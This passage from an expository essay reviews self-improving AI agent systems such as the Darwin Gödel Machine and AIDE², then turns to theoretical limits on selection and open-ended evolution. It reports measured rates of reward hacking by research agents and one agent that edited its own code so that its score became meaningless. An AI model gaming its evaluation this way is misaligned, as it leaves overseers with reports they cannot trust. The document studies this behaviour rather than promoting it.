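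The advantage faded in a longer run. When all parts could evolve for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Better editing saved time early on, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result. The researchers see the higher median as a sign that improvements might accumulate. That is possible, but another five runs could easily reverse the difference.

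### Sharing discoveries between lineages

Farmer and Belin expected machines to evolve faster by passing on what they had learned. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents inherit improvements only from their own ancestors. If one lineage discovers a better search tool, the others have to discover it themselves.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) removed this barrier. Their system chooses two parents at a time and combines their records, including code changes, logs and failed attempts. Each parent then uses the combined record to write its own successor. The system ranks parents by their benchmark score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. An agent is more novel if it solves different tasks from the agents most similar to it.

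The method scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent. The method's best agent on SWE-bench had eight of the nine most useful new tools, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The four tools it lacked had appeared in that system, but in lineages that did not lead to the best agent.

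The gain during each run is harder to interpret. SWE-bench scores began at 20.0 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, but Weng and colleagues switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run, so some of the later improvement came from the new model and not from the agents' own changes. The comparison between the two systems is fairer because both switched models at the equivalent point. The 88.3 per cent score on Polyglot is also well above the 52.0 per cent for Aider, a coding agent designed by people, but Aider used GPT-5, so the agents differed in model as well as design.

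Weng and colleagues also deliberately introduced bugs into agents. Group evolution repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average over five trials, compared with 5.0 for agents that evolved alone. The test is useful, but it favored the group because each faulty agent there had a partner without the bug. It shows how much a working example helps, but not that groups are better at solving problems none of their members has solved.

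### AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same idea to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version only if it beats the best so far. The outer loop makes this comparison using hidden scores, separate from the ones the research agent sees while it works. This makes it harder for the agent to win by exploiting the visible scores.

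In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that staff at Weco AI had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent alternated between different strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also replaced the growing history in its prompts with short summaries, which made the prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Some of its new code did nothing useful. For example, one rule was meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on the final tests.

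The improvements carried over to four benchmarks not used in selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, though an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of them.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then put the code into complete training programs to see whether the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last, compared with 39 per cent for the human-designed agent. There were only 38 cases, so these rates correspond to about 21, 12 and 15 cases. The difference between 12 and 15 is too small to show that the evolved agent was less prone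 to reward hacking than the human-designed one. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, though it is not clear which rewrites caused it.

One rewrite changed the evaluation itself. A scoring script failed on every test case if a single case crashed, and the agent wrote a patch that fixed this and made the score more accurate. The agent that removed its markers also affected how it was judged by editing its own code, but its edit made the score meaningless.

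#### The ignition test

During the eight-day run, the human-designed agent made all the rewrites, and each successful version became the starting point for the next. The run shows that one AI agent can repeatedly improve another. It doesn't show whether the improved agent is better at making further improvements, because that agent never did any of the rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in their "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent. Both started by improving the same research agent, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The step-47 agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-designed agent took about 40. But their average final grades were nearly identical, at 0.780 and 0.782, and results varied so much between runs that the researchers called the test inconclusive.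 More runs would help, but they considered them too expensive.

### How much of this is competition?

Agents in these systems compete to become parents, but they do not play against each other. An agent's score in the Darwin Gödel Machine is the percentage of tasks it solves. Other agents affect its chance of being chosen as a parent, but not its score. Hyperagents work the same way.

Group-Evolving Agents comes slightly closer to coevolution, because an agent becomes less novel when others solve the same tasks. AIDE² has even less competition than the Darwin Gödel Machine, since each new version has to beat only the current best. In all four systems, selection is mostly imposed by a fixed benchmark that people chose.

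Scores on a fixed benchmark are directly comparable across generations, so a population can't appear to improve by cycling through the same strategies. But the tasks don't get harder as the agents improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest in both of their papers that tasks could evolve along with the agents, as the obstacle courses did in POET. That might keep selection going for longer, though researchers would then need an outside test to tell whether the agents had improved.

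### Do later versions improve faster?

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes better systems from systems that are better at improving. A system has positive "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires these gains to continue from one system to the next.

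Suppose the first version of an agent needs 100 attempts to produce a second version that scores 10 points higher. If the second version also needs 100 attempts to add another 10 points, the agent has improved but its rate of improvement has not. If the second version needs only 80 attempts and the third needs 64, each version is better at improving than the last, which is continuing recursive gain. A graph of scores over time may rise in both cases, so researchers need to compare how many attempts each version needs for the same gain.

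The term is now used more loosely. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), it often refers to systems that improve prompts, tools or other code while the language model stays frozen. The paper also describes Duan and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement. A system could reach the highest level by changing how it improves, even if the change doesn't make it improve any faster.

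Hyperagents provide the best evidence of a single recursive gain, because the evolved editor produced much better agents than the original one in the same number of attempts. But the experiment compared only two editors, so it does not show that a third would improve on the second by as much. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides weaker evidence of the same kind, and the ignition test did not settle the question for AIDE². The gains in Group-Evolving Agents came partly from a change of model, so that system is even less suitable for measuring acceleration.

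An improved editor may also face a harder job. The first edits may fix obvious faults, such as answers in the wrong format, leaving subtler problems for later edits. An editor could therefore become more skilled and still take longer to achieve the next improvement. A fair comparison would give old and new editors the same agent to improve, as the ignition test did, and repeat this across several generations of editors.

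Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask the same question about AI development as a whole. In their models, acceleration depends on the strength of feedback loops. They calculate this strength by multiplying elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in research output improves AI by 0.8 per cent. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to another 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and so on, for a total approaching 1.67 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

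A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow improvements, which raise scores on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that help with other valuable work. The distinction matters for systems like AIDE² because an agent might become much better at optimising code without becoming equally good at choosing research questions. The calculation relies on existing estimates of uncertain quantities, and the paper lists measurements that AI companies could publish to improve it.

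## How fast can selection work, and what does directed search add?

The speed of selection is limited because it can spread only variants that already exist in the population, and only through differences in how many surviving offspring individuals have. A system that generates and tests variants of itself, as the self-editing agents did, can adapt much faster, but it needs a reliable evaluator.

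### Variation sets the pace

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" links the speed of evolution to variety. In the version that *Consistency Principle in Biological Dynamical Systems* (2008) uses, the speed is proportional to the variance that comes from genetic differences. A simple form of the theorem follows from an equation by George Price. If offspring inherit a trait z exactly and w is an individual's number of offspring, the average trait changes in one generation by

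Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. If the trait is the number of offspring itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

Suppose half the programs in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. The mean number of copies is 2 and the variance is 1. Selection should raise the mean by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.5 here. Three quarters of the next generation come from the better type, so the new mean is 2.5. The variance is now 0.75, so the next rise is only 0.3. Selection uses up the variance it depends on, so without new variants the mean can never pass 3.

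### One bit per generation

Information theory gives a limit for longer periods. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If one individual in 1,024 has a useful variant, giving it to the whole population adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Suppose each pair has four offspring, of which two survive on average. Even if all the carriers' offspring survive, the carriers' share can only double each generation, so the variant needs ten generations to take over. With N offspring per pair, the share can grow by a factor of at most N/2, and selection can add at most

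log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

Worden derived this limit in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). The limit covers all of an organism's traits together, so faster evolution of the brain leaves less room for the immune system to evolve. An online essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, turned the idea into a flat rule that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation.

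J. B. S. Haldane showed that spreading a variant to everyone in a population takes the same number of deaths however strong selection is. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number equals the information gained. Stronger selection therefore does not reduce the number of deaths needed to gain a given amount of information.

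Most evolution would be far slower than the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The right design has about one chance in a trillion of appearing all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At each stage, about one individual in 16 has the right combination by chance, and the descendants of these individuals need about 130 generations to become half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

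### The dispute over recombination

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found that populations can gain information much faster when they mix their genes, a process called recombination. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, but with recombination it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

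Suppose G is 10,000 and every position starts at random. Individuals then have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if that half survives, the survivors have about 40 more good positions than the population average. Recombination puts these positions into new combinations, which restores most of the spread, and the next generation can gain almost as much again. In a large, well-mixed population, nearly all 10,000 positions become good within about 200 generations, an average of 50 bits per generation.

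Worden objects that real fitness does not add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so their contributions multiply, and an eye may not work at all if one part is wrong. He also argues that MacKay's count of good positions is not a useful measure of information, because no observer can tell which positions are good. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes a measure that could also cover selection between groups.

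Multiplication matters less than Worden suggests, because in MacKay's model only an individual's rank decides whether it survives, and ranking by a product gives the same order as ranking by a sum of logarithms. Worden's objection is much stronger for all-or-nothing features. The first program to perform EQU in Avida lost the function if any one of 35 instructions was missing, so a population could not have earned the EQU reward one instruction at a time.

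Recombination lets several useful variants spread at the same time, although Worden says he can think of no way for it to make variants spread faster. Without it, useful variants in different lineages compete, and all but one usually disappear. If the ten stages of Worden's sense organ did not depend on one another, a sexual population could spread all ten at once in about 130 generations and combine them.

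A proof by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, gives a more general limit. They measure information by comparing the possible outcomes of evolution with and without selection. The gain per generation cannot exceed

k × N × C, where C = Σ x w log₂ w.

Here N is the population size, x is each genotype's share of the population, and w is its expected number of offspring relative to the average. C therefore measures variation in fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents.

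Suppose one individual in 100 carries a useful variant. If only that individual may reproduce, the variant takes over at once. This adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6, so selection gains one bit per unit of C. Weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit, because it shifts the odds that the variant will eventually take over without using the C that a fast takeover requires. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because their models left out chance. One bit per generation is a reasonable rule for strong selection on one variant after another, but not a general law.

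In a genetic algorithm, a larger population raises this limit but needs more evaluations. Hledík and colleagues note that stronger selection can speed up progress at first but reduce it later, because it removes variety.

Mutation also destroys information, so some selection is needed just to keep what a population already has. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines an imprisoned geneticist who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. A colleague catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information she could send this way is the most that selection can maintain in a fly's genome.

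If mutation changes each position with probability u, a short genome that selection keeps exact can hold about 0.69/u bits. With recombination, a very long genome in which selection only slightly biases each position can hold about 0.11/u² bits. At one error per 1,000 positions, these limits are about 690 and 115,000 bits. Without recombination, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the population size divided by u. Watkins assumes that fitness adds up across positions, so the advantage of recombination could be much smaller for all-or-nothing features.

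### The growth lost to a mismatch

Lo and Zhao compare selection with directed search in a model simple enough to solve. Individuals choose between two actions, a and b. In each generation one action succeeds for everybody, a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Individuals that chose the successful action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. Members of a lineage inherit a behaviour f, their probability of choosing a.

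A large lineage grows by a factor of mf when a succeeds and m(1 − f) when b succeeds. Growth over many generations is the product of these factors, so its long-run pace depends on their average logarithm:

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The best lineage therefore matches its behaviour to the odds. A lineage that always chose a would die out the first time b succeeded. Any other behaviour loses

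I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This loss, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It equals the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by its assumed probability. It is zero only if the two sets agree.

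If a succeeds with probability 0.8 and a lineage has inherited a behaviour of 0.5, the loss is

0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 per generation.

With two offspring per success, the mismatched lineage stays the same size. A lineage with the right behaviour grows by a factor of 1.6 in four generations out of five and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the fifth. Over five typical generations, it grows by a factor of about 2.6.

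Suppose only one individual in a million has the right behaviour. To make up half the population, its lineage must grow about a million times as much as the rest. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and at an average gain of 0.193 in this logarithm per generation, that takes about 72 generations. Starting from one in a trillion takes about 143, only twice as long, because growth compounds. The lineage may slightly overshoot the halfway mark, which adds at most 2.4 generations to either average. If no individual starts with the right behaviour, it never appears, because the model has no mutation.

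Selection here follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. It multiplies each lineage's share by the probability that the lineage would take the action that succeeded, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) similarly treat a standard model of selection and chance as a learning algorithm and compare it with a Bayesian one.

### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

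Lo and Zhao then let the odds change once, so that most of the population has the wrong behaviour and a small share already has the right one. They compare three ways to adapt:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and only the lineages' shares change.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the mismatched lineage also learns. It closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on.
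- Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates n variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ. An external evaluator keeps the variant closest to the best behaviour, which then learns as before.

In the long run the population's loss shrinks exponentially, at these rates:

| Mechanism | Rate per generation |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) |
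| Agent-directed | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) |

Δ is the growth advantage of the right behaviour over the old one, and Gₙ(ρ) is the gain from search. The 2 appears because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap.

Search always adds something to learning, but learning beats selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example with a loss of 0.193, learning must close more than 17.5 per cent of the gap in each generation. Slower learning can delay adaptation because it makes the lineages more alike, which leaves selection less to act on, and does not close the remaining gap quickly enough to compensate.

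Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations in which the probability of *a* increased from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 began with the right behaviour, learning closed 10 per cent of the gap per generation, and a variant could close at most half of it. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce the loss to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | One variant | Ten variants |
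|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under Darwinian selection, most of the time passes while a rare lineage becomes common. The other two mechanisms avoid this delay because the majority can change its own behaviour. But when learning closed only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to reach the 1 per cent mark, compared with 145 for selection alone.

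### The gain from more variants

If the best possible variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the gain from n variants is

Gₙ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

One variant gives a gain of 1, ten give 2.9, a hundred give 5.2 and ten thousand give 9.8. The gain has no upper limit, but it grows only like the logarithm of the number of variants. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of search that puts speed ahead of cost. In their model, going from 100 variants to 10,000 would less than double the gain, even on the easiest problem.

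On harder problems, where ρ is below 1, the gain always stays below −log(1 − ρ). If a variant can close at most half the gap, that limit is 0.69, and a single variant gives 0.31. If it can close at most a tenth, the limit is 0.105 and a single variant gives 0.052, so even an unlimited number of variants would about double the gain from one.

To adapt with the fewest resources, an agent should therefore search less on hard problems. Suppose learning uses one unit of resources per generation and each variant uses 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the best number of variants is nine when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. If learning closes 60 per cent of the gap, these numbers fall to seven, two and one. The same choices also give the fastest adaptation in real time if the agent must test variants one at a time, because each test then lengthens the generation.

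### Faster progress towards the wrong target

All these results assume that the evaluator's target is the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also prove that if the target is different, search and learning take the lineage there just as fast, and more variants still speed up the approach. By the evaluator's measure, the lineage improves steadily, but its true loss settles above zero.

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8, the lineage starts at 0.5 and the evaluator's target is 0.6. The true loss falls from 0.193 to 0.092 and stays there. A target of 0.99 is more deceptive because the lineage moves towards 0.8 and then past it, so its true performance improves before it gets worse. Its score rises throughout, but its final loss is 0.429, more than twice the starting loss. Extra search would only make the lineage reach that same loss sooner.

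Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake if another lineage already has the right behaviour, because offspring in the model depend on which action succeeds, regardless of which one the evaluator rates highest. The correction is slowest when the error is small. Starting from one in a million, the right lineage would need about 150 generations to become as common as a lineage at 0.6, and nearly 2,000 to match one at 0.75. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine lack this correction because benchmark scores determine which agents become parents.

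### How much the assumptions matter

The comparison puts Darwinian evolution at a disadvantage because selection in the model acts on only two fixed behaviours, while learning and search can reach every value in between. In real populations, mutation could produce intermediate behaviours that spread on the way to the best one.

The model also favours directed search, because every variant moves in the right direction and the evaluator always picks the closest. In the simulations, reducing the loss to 1 per cent means getting within about 0.02 of the right probability, 0.6. An observer who only watched which action succeeded would need about 600 generations to estimate it with a standard error that small. An agent that gets there in six must have an evaluator with much better information, perhaps from many separate tests in each generation. Much of the speed of directed search therefore comes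 from information that the model supplies. Selection alone needs only 145 generations because some individuals start with exactly the right probability.

The model also represents behaviour as a single number, and a random change to that number has an even chance of going the right way. With 100 numbers, a random step a fifth as long as the remaining distance to the goal has only about one chance in six of getting closer. A good language model may propose better steps than chance would, but it would not remove this difficulty. The single-number model also has only one peak. The population that evolved EQU passed through a step that more than halved its fitness, and an evaluator that kept only the best variant would probably have discarded that step.

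The simulations also assume that the best behaviour stays fixed after the one change. If it moved every 50 generations, populations would barely begin to adapt through selection alone, while directed search could still keep up. This assumption therefore does not by itself favour search. Competition is a bigger problem, because the best behaviour would then depend on what rivals do. Faster search could help a lineage keep up with them, but it could also speed up the cycles in which populations lose old defences.

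The formula for the loss assumes that all individuals face the same outcome. If each individual instead faced an independent outcome with a 0.8 chance of favoring *a*, a lineage would grow fastest by always choosing *a*, rather than by matching the odds. A benchmark on which an agent tries many unrelated tasks is closer to this independent case.

The agent controls little of its own evolution. It chooses how many variants to make, but its learning ability, the reach of its variants and the evaluator stay the same in every generation. The model therefore cannot show whether better agents would become better at improving themselves, a question Lo and Zhao leave to future research.

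## What limits how long artificial evolution can keep producing something new?

Fast selection helps little once a population has nothing new left to find. According to Taylor, most evolving systems in artificial life soon settle into a nearly stable state, and none has kept producing forms interesting enough to make its researchers want to keep it running. Explanations include worlds that are too simple, a finite number of possible forms, copying errors, the logic of computation, a lack of computing power, and tests that miss small improvements.

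### Worlds that are too simple

Taylor argues that variation, heredity and selection are not enough for open-ended evolution. He lists five requirements, which he considers necessary and together sufficient:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions
- parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves
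- mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter
- a continuing drive to change, such as evolving rivals.

A design that meets one requirement can make another harder to meet. Tierra's programs are robust because they cannot overwrite their neighbours. This protection made long runs possible, but it also limits how programs can affect one another, which weakens the pressure on them to change. Tierra's processor, which turns a program's code into behaviour, cannot evolve.

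In his later paper on evolutionary innovations, Taylor described thirteen routes by which organisms can keep evolution going, such as changing their own mutation rates or altering the environment in which they and others compete. He concluded that all these routes only help a population explore forms that are already possible. For example, an arms race could never produce a bird in a simulated world without air, even if it kept producing faster runners for a very long time.

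To go further, a system needs a source of new possibilities. In nature, the laws of physics and chemistry already contained them, and Taylor notes that the most impressive artificial examples come from physical hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve a circuit that produced a regular signal. Some of the circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Nobody had included radio in the experiment, but the circuits could pick it up because they were physical objects. In a simulation, the programmer has to write richer laws or connect the system to something outside it. For the second approach, Taylor suggests trading programs that find new sources of data on the Internet.

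Organisms also need a way to reach the new possibilities. One way is for a part that evolved for one purpose to turn out to have another use. Taylor imagines a set of turning cogwheels that gains a rod, which strikes a metal sheet on every turn. The machine now makes regular sounds, although nothing in it had involved sound before. Most simulated parts have too few properties for this to happen. Another way is to combine parts into something with a new function. Amino acids joined in the right order can make a protein that responds to light, whereas batteries joined in a row only give a higher voltage.

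Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) distinguish new states from new rules in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*. New states are easy to produce, since counting upwards yields one at every step. Building a system whose own activity produces new rules is much harder. A program that rewrites another program only partly achieves this, because the rewriting program's own rules still come from outside.

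The evidence that simple worlds limit evolution is good but incomplete. Tierra and Avida levelled off in simple worlds, and the hide-and-seek agents had few strategies left to discover. Adding tasks raised complexity in Avida, but moving Tierra to the Internet, a far richer environment, did not raise its complexity. A richer world therefore does not guarantee that evolution will keep producing something new. Taylor's claim that his five requirements are sufficient is still untested.

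### Running out of possible forms

Evolution cannot keep finding new forms forever if only a finite number exist. Sayama (2018), in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, points out that evolution may stop long before it has tried them all, because once a population finds a form that no other can noticeably beat, that form takes over.

Sayama's remedy is to let individuals form groups and then select among the groups. With 1,000 types of particle, there are 500,500 possible pairs and about 167 million possible groups of three. If groups can be any size, the number of possible groups is infinite. Sayama calls this jump a "cardinality leap", after the mathematical term for the size of a set.

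Selection then needs a score for groups of every size. Sayama used a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. In his model, Hash Chemistry, particles drift around a square. The computer repeatedly picks a random group of neighbours and calculates its hash score f, between 0 and 1. The group dies with probability 1 − f and copies itself with a probability close to f, or lower if the area is crowded. Each particle also has a 1 per cent chance of changing type at each step.

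In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, all 1,000 particle types appeared early, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising almost linearly, and their average size also grew. To check whether selection was responsible, Sayama replaced the hash score with a fresh random number each time, and all 100 populations died out. When he raised the random scores enough for most populations to survive, they produced about three times as many new groups as the original ones, but the average group size soon stopped growing. Of these two trends, only the growth in size is therefore evidence of adaptation.

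That growth was very slow. According to the curve that Sayama fitted, the average size at step t was about

1.89 + 0.318 ln t.

This gives 4.3 particles at step 2,000, and adding one more would take a run about 23 times as long. A curve with a ceiling of 5.9 particles fitted almost as well. Sayama also acknowledges that the number of possible groups was finite, because he limited how many particles could occupy one area.

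Later versions grew faster. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed space from the model and reports much stronger growth in size. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, add that this version had little diversity and study a newer one on a grid, where an individual is a connected patch of occupied cells. The computer picks two occupied cells at random, calculates a hash score for the patch around each, and copies the winner over the loser with some errors.

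The results depended on the size of the grid. On grids 200 cells wide, typical patches still had only two or three cells after 20,000 steps, yet new patterns kept appearing. With 1,000 cell types, as in the paper's smaller experiments, there are about 20 billion possible patterns of three connected cells, so a population can keep finding new ones for a very long time without producing anything larger.

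On grids at least 320 cells wide, half or more of the runs produced a giant patch that filled about 65 per cent of the space. Large patches get more chances to copy themselves because the computer picks cells rather than patches, so a patch with a tenth of all occupied cells takes part in 19 per cent of contests. The giants spread through this advantage rather than by having the best scores, and average scores in these runs tended to fall as average size rose. Small grids usually prevented giants by cutting off whatever crossed the edge. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including on small grids. Although there were only five runs for each grid size, this is convincing evidence that the cutting had prevented giants.

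Growth of this kind is of doubtful interest. Horiguchi and Sayama themselves describe size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity, and a higher score in Hash Chemistry does not mean that a pattern can do anything new. The hash function also gives similar patterns unrelated scores, so a good pattern provides no clue to a better one. This conflicts with Taylor's requirement for useful paths between viable forms. Living things have such paths. For example, a slightly better eye can be the starting point for another improvement.

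A different experiment produced patterns that depended more on one another. For some contests, Horiguchi and Sayama calculated a single hash score from both patches together. The winner then depended on the pairing, so patterns could beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Populations explored the most patterns when about 40 per cent of contests were scored this way. When all contests were, patterns stayed small and none became dominant.

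Arend Hintze built a simple system that he said met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. He concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agrees about the definitions but defends open-endedness as a subject in its own right. Hash Chemistry supports both views because it shows that endless variety is easy to generate, which makes the processes that produce new abilities more worth studying.

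### Copying errors

Even if better forms exist, a population can lose them through copying errors. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971. Suppose the best program in a population leaves σ copies for every copy that its rivals leave. It has L instructions, and each is miscopied with probability u. The probability of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L.

If errors almost never recreate the best program, it can persist only if σQ is greater than 1. For small error rates, this means that

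L < ln σ / u.

The error threshold limits how long a program can get before copying errors outweigh its reproductive advantage. In the EQU experiment, Avida miscopied 0.25 per cent of instructions. At that rate, a program of 50 instructions copies itself perfectly 88 per cent of the time. If it reproduces twice as fast as its rivals, its lineage grows 1.76 times as fast as theirs. A program of 400 instructions copies itself perfectly only 37 per cent of the time, so with the same advantage its lineage grows only 0.73 times as fast and dies out. The limit with this advantage is about 277 instructions, and it rises only to about 1,200 if the program reproduces 20 times as fast as its rivals.

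The threshold raises a puzzle about the origin of life. Long genomes need accurate copying, but the molecules that correct copying errors can only be encoded by long genomes. A programmer can avoid this problem by lowering the error rate. Many errors are harmless, which also raises the limit. If half of them have no effect, the limit in the Avida example doubles to about 550 instructions.

An archive offers even better protection. About half the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code, but the system could always return to a stored parent.

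These remedies make copying errors manageable for machines. Copying too accurately can also stall a population, as the low mutation rates that evolved in Avida suggest.

### The logic of computation

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) proved that a strong form of open-ended evolution requires undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

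They consider systems that follow a fixed, computable rule and have an unlimited number of possible states. Anyone who knows the rule S, the starting state M₀ and the number of steps t can calculate the current state Mₜ. Therefore

K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + a constant,

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces something. It takes only about 20 bits to write the number one million. However elaborate the system looks after a million steps, its shortest description is only slightly longer than that of its rule and starting state.

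Kolmogorov complexity (K) is a poor measure of complexity because random strings score highest. The proof therefore uses measures that give random strings low values, such as sophistication, which counts only the part of a description that captures structure. In the strong form of open-ended evolution, complexity on such a measure keeps rising and never falls back far. The system is adapted at a given moment if a short program can compute the environment from the system's state.

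Suppose a program could list every moment at which the system is adapted. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues show that complexity at infinitely many of these moments would then grow no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of each moment's place in the list. In base 2, this double logarithm is about 4 for the millionth moment and about 5 for the trillionth, and such growth is too slow for the strong form. A system that achieves the strong form must therefore adapt at moments that no program can list in advance.

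The theorem does not rule out open-ended evolution, nor does it imply that an undecidable system will achieve it. The paper's example approaches the "busy beaver" numbers, which give the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. No computer could run this example in full, because its evolution rule requires solving the halting problem.

#### Finite machines

Real computers have a finite number of states, so a program without outside input must eventually repeat itself. Its whole future is decidable in principle, because someone could run it until it repeats. Finite memory is therefore enough, even without the theorem, to make the strong form of open-ended evolution impossible on such a machine.

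In practice, the limit is extremely remote. Tierra's memory held 60,000 instructions of five bits each, so it had 2^300,000 possible states, a number with about 90,000 digits. No run could come close to visiting them all. Neither the theorem nor the certainty of eventual repetition explains why Tierra stopped producing anything new within a few billion steps.

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) proposes a definition that finite systems can meet. It requires one part of a system to go longer without repeating than it could in isolation. For example, an organism described by 10 bits has 1,024 states, so it must repeat within 1,024 steps if nothing affects it. If it interacts with an environment of 20 bits, the whole system has about a billion states, so the organism's sequence of states can continue much longer without repeating. *The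 Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) uses a similar definition and notes that the states need not become more complex.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that no intelligent system can be an unlimited source of novelty, because every physical system is finite. Any unlimited supply would have to come from outside the system. The argument is reasonable for an infinite future, but a finite system could still produce more novelty than anyone could ever examine.

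#### Random Boolean networks

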